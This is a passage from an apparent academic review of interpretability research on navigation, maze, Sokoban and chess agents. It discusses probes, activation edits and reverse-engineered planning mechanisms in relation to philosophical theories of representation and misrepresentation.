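Probes also have to be simple, so that they don't compute the feature themselves. Researchers usually limit them to weighted sums of activations, and often penalise them for using many units. They can also train a probe on shuffled labels. If it still learns them, it must be memorising, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the activations encode the feature.

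These limits can also hide information. McGrath and colleagues imagine a layer that marks the square of any enemy queen under attack. A probe that can use only a few units might check the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss attacks on the others.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to navigate digital replicas of real houses. The agents' only inputs were the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. They received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in their design favoured building a map.

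In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, mostly by following walls. They scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with route efficiency. A simple hand-written method that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46% on the same measure, even when told which way to turn at each wall.

Wijmans and colleagues looked for collisions, which the agents had no sensor for. Probing for the agent's own position would have shown nothing, since the position is part of the input. A linear probe on the memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, against 50% for guessing. With only 10 of the 3,072 units, it still reached 96%. Two successive observations already contain the evidence of a collision, because a forward step that hits something changes the agent's position in an unusual way. But a weighted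 sum of coordinates cannot generally pick out an unusually short step, because steps go in every direction, so the network seems to have done that computation itself.

The researchers looked for maps by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. They scored each plan by dividing the open floor area it shared with the true plan by the total area that either plan showed as open. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same routes. Training therefore made a large difference, although the plans were far from complete.

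The decoder was more powerful than a linear probe, and it could learn what houses are usually like. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of the map therefore came from the decoder. This does not explain the difference between trained and untrained agents, because the decoder for each could learn the same facts about houses.

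In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues copied the agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory, and had it make the same journey from the beginning. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points higher than the first. An agent that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower than the second agent, so the stored memory accounts for 13 of the 22 points and the second agent's training presumably accounts for the rest. Memories from an untrained network were no better than empty ones.

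The memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. Either result is hard to explain if the memory stored only a route. But the experiment shows what a second agent can learn to do with the memory, and the first agent may use it differently. The first agent does rely on its memory. It almost never reached the goal without any, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

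The map also left out some detail about detours. A decoder was worse at recovering the agent's past positions when they were part of a detour that looped back on itself. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory keeps mainly what matters for reaching the goal.

The result did not extend to agents with a depth camera, which navigated more efficiently. The researchers found no convincing evidence of floor plans in these agents' memory and suspect that the agents had easier solutions available. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates also seems to have managed without a general ability to map. It memorised the shortest paths and always succeeded in that house, but it failed every time in new ones.

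Grid cells, part of the mammalian brain's spatial code, are active at regularly spaced locations. Wijmans and colleagues recount that Banino and colleagues reported similar units in 2018 in a recurrent network trained to track its position rather than to earn reward, and that a navigation agent could use them. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the task itself produces such units or whether they depend on how the designers encode the positions the network must report. Wijmans and colleagues left open whether their own agents had grid-like units.

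### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a value estimate and a probability for each move, which a tree search then uses. McGrath and colleagues probed the network without the search. They took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and 116 concepts of their own. They trained probes at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

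Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards predicted it with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose through the layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search. But they warn that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. The probe for mating threats, for example, might instead be detecting an exposed king. Testing it on new positions would not reveal this if exposed kings and mating threats go together there too.

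Some concepts, including threats in general, were much easier to predict from early layers than from later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a way that a linear probe misses. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network never represented threats.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows exchanges to their end, so its scoring function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The activations therefore seem to track something slightly different from the Stockfish score that the researchers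 chose as the label.

All 40 of the food probe's errors occur when the door and the food do not coincide. This is good evidence that H responds to the door, though on Millikan's account H could still mean food.

Probes can find only features that someone has thought to label. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searches AlphaZero's activations for directions that correspond to chess ideas missing from human play. The researchers kept a direction only if they could use it to teach another AI agent. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining directions to test whether people could understand and apply the ideas. This method depends less on existing human concepts, but it doesn't settle what a newly found direction represents.

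### Neurons and directions as vehicles

A linear probe assigns a weight to each unit, and together the weights define a direction in activation space. The vehicle appears to be a single neuron, like H, if one weight is large and the others are zero, or a pattern across neurons if many weights matter. The weights alone are not enough to tell which it is, because training the probe with a penalty for using many units favours a small set even when the network spreads the information widely.

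For several years, many researchers thought that individual neurons were usually the wrong place to look for features. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons encodes them as overlapping directions. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses one with 34 million units, trained on a language model's activations. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although the language model itself interpreted them.

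Different settings produce larger or smaller sets of units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether there must be one correct set. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level. Mallory similarly argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle at once.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main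 job if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Work at Anthropic supports a similar conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A group of neurons may therefore still carry more of the information than any single neuron, even if each one is understandable.

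Whether neurons are understandable is also a separate question from how few of them a model needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that a language model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept just the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

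This evidence comes from image and language models, so it may not carry over to a navigation agent's memory. It also concerns the vehicles of representation more than their content. H has only one function and isn't tangled, but we still have to decide whether that function is to indicate a door or food.

### Harding's three conditions as tests

A probe's accuracy measures only correlation, which cannot show that a state is wrong. Harding turns the three requirements for representation into tests that go beyond accuracy:

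- Information: train a probe for the property and check that it succeeds on new cases.
- Use: change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay the same. The system should get worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: take a case where the system failed and change the activations so that probes predict the true value of the property. The system should do better.

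The change in performance also has to match the information the researchers removed. Suppose a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If researchers remove information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

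Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network, because nobody knows exactly how it extracts information from the activations. One probe is not enough, because the network might extract the same information in a different way. For instance, a nonlinear probe may still find a property after researchers erase everything that linear probes can find. Harding therefore recommends training several probes for each property and regards the tests as an ideal that experiments can only approximate.

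Suppose that food always lies at one end of the corridor or the other and that the agent goes left when H is inactive. H passes the information test for both door and food. If researchers fix H at one value, the agent always goes the same way and finds food in 50% of episodes instead of 96%. This shows that the agent uses H, but fixing H removes the information about the door and the food together, so it does not meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone.

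The misrepresentation test looks more promising. It seems to favour food as the content, but this result depends on the researchers' choice of finding food as the measure of success, much as in success semantics. If they set H to match the location of the food in the 40 episodes where the two differ, the agent succeeds every time. There is no similar correction for "green door", because H already matches the door's location in every episode. Setting H to match the food also makes a door probe wrong in all 40 episodes. Harding accepts that when two properties are this closely linked, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

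Some researchers omit the third condition. Yetman objects that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the condition as redundant for its purposes and instead assesses whether belief-like states are accurate. Dropping the condition makes the tests easier to pass but leaves researchers with less basis for deciding which of two contents a state has.

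### Beliefs, goals and the limits of information and use

We cannot tell what an agent takes to be true just by finding a concept in its activations. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know whether the system treats the thought as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers calls trying to find this out propositional interpretability, after "propositional attitude", the philosophers' term for states such as believing or wanting that something is so. The ultimate aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

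Probes can recover whole propositions in simple settings. Researchers have decoded the state of the board from a network trained to predict legal Othello moves, although that network never learned from reward. Chalmers describes a method that finds names and countries in a language model's activations and then works out who lives where, such as whether it is Greg or someone else who lives in Italy. But each probe needs labels, so researchers must know what is true in the situation and decide in advance what to look for. This is easy in a board game or a simulated house, but much harder for an agent that works on the open internet.

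Chalmers doubts that probing can identify a system's goals without independent information about what those goals are. Researchers seem to have this information for some reinforcement-learning agents, because they supply the goal as an input. But a probe that recovers this input does not settle how to interpret it, because "get to the green door" may fit it as well as "get to the food".

Even complete knowledge of what a state correlates with and what it does might leave its content open. Chalmers writes that most theories of content rely on information, use or both, and that philosophers widely doubt either is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like addition or democracy, which use handles better, though it often leaves several contents possible. Many philosophers therefore combine the two, but Chalmers thinks nobody is close to a complete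 theory. On this view, the possibility of error is more a requirement that a good theory must meet than something that helps to fix content.

Combining information and use does not by itself determine what H represents. H correlates most closely with the door, and the agent uses it to get food, so a combined theory also needs an account of which matters more, or what each contributes. Chalmers suggests that information may matter most for perception and use for thought, but H is both the agent's only perception of the door and its entire decision to go right.

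## Changing internal states and reverse-engineering the network

To test whether agents use the information that probes find, researchers have changed the internal states of networks that solve mazes, push boxes and play chess. In one case, they also worked out from the weights how the network produces those states.

### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese was right in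 71.4%. The agent therefore seemed to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels thus affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

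Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network. When they set it to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. Squares far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to target, and editing all eleven channels was only slightly more effective than editing one. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

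The edited activation might be a false statement, "the cheese is here", or an instruction, "go here", that the agent carries out. The experiment cannot distinguish between these because the agent's only response to cheese is to go to it.

### A Sokoban agent with a plan

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Whether a move is good often depends on what will happen many moves later.

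Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free Sokoban agent whose recurrent network has three layers and runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per layer for every square. Agents of this design outperform MuZero at Sokoban and do better with extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that the solve rate improves by 4.7% when the network receives the first observation ten times before acting, which is consistent with planning but does not prove it.

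Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that this agent would plan square by square, so they trained probes to read two things from its memory:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter a given square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square

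Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could label a position only after seeing what the agent did next. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. They needed little more than the activations for the square in question, which suggests that the network stores information about a square in the activations for that square.

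When the decoded values are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the arrows first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over these ticks, which the researchers interpret as the plan improving. But the scores measure how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so they would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan.

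Bush and colleagues intervened using the directions in activation space that the probes had learned. Adding the direction for "left" to the memory of a square, for instance, should make the network represent "left" there. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the direction for "never" along that route and the direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

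| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar size sometimes diverted the agent too, though their success varied widely between sets. The probe directions worked much more often, especially for the agent's own path. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows then traced the long route, although the researchers had added an arrow at only one of its squares. The network seems to have computed the rest of the new plan itself.

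The ability to plan also seems to develop along with the arrows. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read the arrows well.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues examined another network of the same design and worked out much of how it stores and builds a plan. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. After the first push has happened, the plan for the later push moves into a short-term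 channel.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels. They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. This succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% of the time with the channels for the agent's own path. Using probes for the same edits succeeded 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. They conclude that the probes had given weight to some channels that only correlate with the plan.

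The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and start short paths next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Others extend these paths. If "box right" is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. Similar kernels work backward from the targets. Kernels for turning are weaker, so a path continues straight on until something stops it.
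3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases a dead end, so that another path can take over.
4. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. When they made the activity at certain walls positive, the path ran straight through a wall and the network failed to find the correct route. When they removed the connections between "box down" and "box right", two equally good routes both stayed active. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

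The extension kernels encode part of a transition model, since they contain the information that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The theorems about competent agents could show at most that a policy carries such information, perhaps scattered across a huge table. Here the information is in identifiable weights that the network uses for every box and every square. If a push started to move boxes two squares, someone could in principle correct all the agent's plans by changing these kernels. The kernels should also count as a model on both sides of the dispute about what makes something a model. They contain information about the effects of actions, and they work because neighbouring positions in the memory stand for neighbouring squares.

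### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported signs of a similar ability in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that works like AlphaZero. The paper studied the program's network without the tree search, on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. Moves by both sides are counted, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

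For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected the network's answer but hardly affected the weaker version's, because such changes probably matter only to a player that looks ahead. Then they ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. In one layer, patching it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

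Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million numbers of this kind to zero in that part could reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

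*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these results to the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The network also considers more than one line of play, since altering the squares that matter to one line often made it choose the other. The importance of a future move varied greatly with the type of position, so the network may not look ahead in the same way everywhere. Probes could also find the opponent's replies, but patching showed no significant direct effect from them.

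### Predictions and instructions

We can describe a right-pointing arrow in the Sokoban network as a prediction that a box will go right or as an instruction to push it right. Bush and colleagues lean towards prediction, and they trained their probes on what the agent later did. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a propensity to move in a certain direction. The interventions fit both descriptions, because if researchers add an arrow and the agent follows it, the arrow is both a true prediction and an instruction that the agent carried out.

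A case where the arrow and the outcome differ would be more informative, such as a push that fails to move the box because the floor is slippery. If the arrow is like Millikan's shopping list, the agent should push again, and if it is like the inventory, the arrow should change. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a step disappears from the plan once the network's input shows the agent and the box in their new positions. If the box stayed where it was, the arrow would presumably stay too and the agent would push again, which would make the arrow more like an item on a shopping list.

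Ward's account of directives supports the same conclusion, since it requires that a state can bring about one outcome through different behaviours. To push a box right, the agent has to stand on its left, and the same arrow may lead it to walk up, down or around a wall to get there, depending on where it starts. The network also has separate channels that hold only the agent's next move, and these are closer to mere triggers.

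But the arrow also has a descriptive role. The extension kernels continue the path from it, which helps the network work out where the box would end up. Millikan allows that one state can have both descriptive and directive content, and the arrow is a good candidate. It describes where a push would take the box and, if the network keeps the plan, leads the agent to make that push.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the arrows to value estimates, because positive activity spreads from targets, negative activity spreads from obstacles, and the network selects the direction with the strongest activity. The comparison is imperfect because the strength of the arrows does not reflect a route's length. The agent loses 0.1 in reward at every step, so a value estimate should be lower for a longer route. The agent still tends to take the shorter of two routes, because the two ends of a short path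 meet sooner.

### Abandoned plans

Before the Sokoban network finds a workable route, its memory may contain one that leads to a dead end. If the arrows that represent a route predict what the agent will do, every abandoned route was a false prediction. If they are instructions, abandoning a route cancels them, and nothing was false. They could also be suggestions that have not yet been adopted, in which case a dead-end route is no more a mistake than a bad move that a chess player considers and rejects.

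When two routes are equally good, both can be active for the first few ticks, although the box cannot take both. The routes would contradict each other if they were predictions, so it is more natural to treat early arrows as suggestions and to say the agent has committed only once one route has suppressed the other. The scores would then rise over the 15 extra ticks more because the agent is choosing a route than because it is correcting errors.

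A path through a wall is different, because no box could follow it. When Taufeeque and colleagues produced such a path by changing the network's activity at walls, the network represented an impossible push as possible. This seems to be a misrepresentation even if the path was only a suggestion.

A chess network can find the right plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network into the part that produces the final answer, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network ended up choosing a different one. Its look-ahead was working, since the later moves of the winning line were still readable and still affected the output. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe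 moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference for safety made it choose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

The stored moves in these puzzles make more sense as conditional statements than as predictions of what the network will play, because the predictions would be false. One such statement is "if the knight goes to this square and the pawn takes it, the rook can give checkmate," which is true whether or not the network plays the knight move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move it chose. Showing that a state affects the output therefore doesn't show that the agent will act on it.

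### Causal abstraction

Saying that the Sokoban agent follows arrows is a much simpler description than listing its weights and activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a general account of when a network implements a simpler algorithm. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. A function τ translates the states of N into values of A's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on N into interventions on A. The account requires that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

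τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it. This condition resembles the one for a model that matches its environment, but it compares a network with an algorithm.

In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches in a separate variable, then compares the two variables. To test for this algorithm, researchers run the network on an input whose second pair matches, and copy the state that corresponds to the second variable into a run whose second pair doesn't match. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change. Geiger and colleagues report that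 a trained network does implement it, but that the variables correspond to directions in activation space, not to sets of neurons.

The state that corresponds to the second variable can then mean "the second pair matches" because of its role in the algorithm. The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents and does not explain why they do.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that may fit the network better. Suppose that one particular mismatched pair puts the network into the state that normally goes with matching pairs, and the network gives the wrong answer. Under the simple algorithm, this state misrepresents the pair as matching, but the network does not implement that algorithm exactly. A slightly more complicated algorithm fits the network perfectly, with a variable that means "the pair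 matches or is this particular pair", and under that algorithm the state is correct. We might prefer the simple algorithm because it predicts more about new cases, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, much as in Buckner's theory.

This is the disjunction problem again, and simplicity will not always solve it. For the corridor agent, "go right if there is food to the right" allows for error, but it is no simpler than "go right if there is a green door", which fits H perfectly, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer "food".

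Researchers face this problem whenever they label a state. They can widen the label to cover every exception, in which case no state can be in error, or they can call every exception an error, in which case they can defend almost any label. The choice affects attempts to detect lies from a system's internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that, on the usual definition, speakers lie only if they do not believe what they say, whereas a false statement may be an honest error. To tell lies from errors by looking inside a system, researchers have to be able to recognise when an internal state is itself mistaken.

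### Unnatural states and chosen concepts

An intervention may put a network into a state it would never enter by itself, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Mini and colleagues chose the strength of their edit by trying different values in one maze. Copying activations from a real run ensures that each value can occur, but the combination may still be unnatural. For example, the cheese channels may indicate one place while other parts of the network respond to cheese somewhere else.

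Researchers try to limit this problem. Jenner and colleagues kept the altered boards very similar to the originals. Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest from the current board. Bush and colleagues showed that disturbances of similar size in random directions were usually not enough to have the same effect. A malfunction is also an unlikely explanation for their results, since a malfunctioning agent would be unlikely to solve a level by a coherent alternative route.

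Researchers also choose which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which the agent will push a box, but they could have probed for the direction in which it should push the box. The two labels agree whenever the agent plays well, and the same edits would have worked. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a probe with labels, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Taufeeque and colleagues partly addressed this problem for Sokoban by finding the plan without a probe, but they still had to decide what to call each channel and could not interpret 21 of the 96.

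The choice of translation also matters. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, however complicated, then under mild assumptions every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. Geiger and colleagues, who discuss the theorem, accept the broad definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. The account of the Sokoban network does well by this standard, because researchers used it to make the agent solve a level 16 times the area of any it had trained on.

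### The charge of circularity

Researchers often conclude that an agent has a world model because editing its internal state changes its behaviour as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that using this test to establish a world model "risks circular reasoning". They point out that an agent can pass the test only if it acts well when the world changes in these ways, and an earlier theorem showed that any agent able to do this must have a causal world model.

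The argument is not circular, even if only agents with a world model can pass the test, because researchers check whether the agent responds in the right way instead of assuming it will. The agent can fail this check. Editing the first layer of the Sokoban network, for example, redirected the box in only 56.2% of attempts.

The objection is stronger against how researchers describe the results. To judge whether a response is appropriate, they have to decide what the edited state stands for. When an edit leads the maze agent to an empty square, they may say that the agent acts as if there were cheese there. They could also say, without mentioning cheese, that the agent goes wherever activity in a certain channel is highest.

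The main theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it relies only on the agent's success. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, such theorems don't limit how complicated the translation from agent to model can be. Reverse engineering is more direct, because anyone can verify from the weights that a kernel moves activity one square to the right, without assuming that the agent has a world model. Showing that the activity is about a box requires further evidence.

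### Forcing H on

Suppose researchers force H on in an episode with no green door and food on the left, and the agent goes right. This confirms that H drives the movement, but the agent would go right whichever of the five candidate contents H had.

Forcing H on is also a poor way to find out when H is wrong. Geiger and colleagues illustrate misrepresentation by setting a variable to a value that does not fit the input. But in this episode all four descriptive contents are false at once, because there is nothing green, no door and no food on the right, and going right has poor prospects. If H means "go right", there is no error, because the agent did go right.

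H affects only whether the agent goes right, so researchers who intervene on H have no other effect to look for. An intervention would reveal more if the agent could also open doors and eat, and H affected both. If forcing H on then made the agent reach for a handle at the end of the empty corridor, this would support "door" as H's content, while opening its mouth would support "food". The box arrows in the Sokoban network do have several uses, since they extend a path, suppress rival arrows and bring the agent to the correct side of the box. Researchers can therefore rule out "go right" as the content of a "box right" arrow, because the agent may have to go left first to get behind the box.
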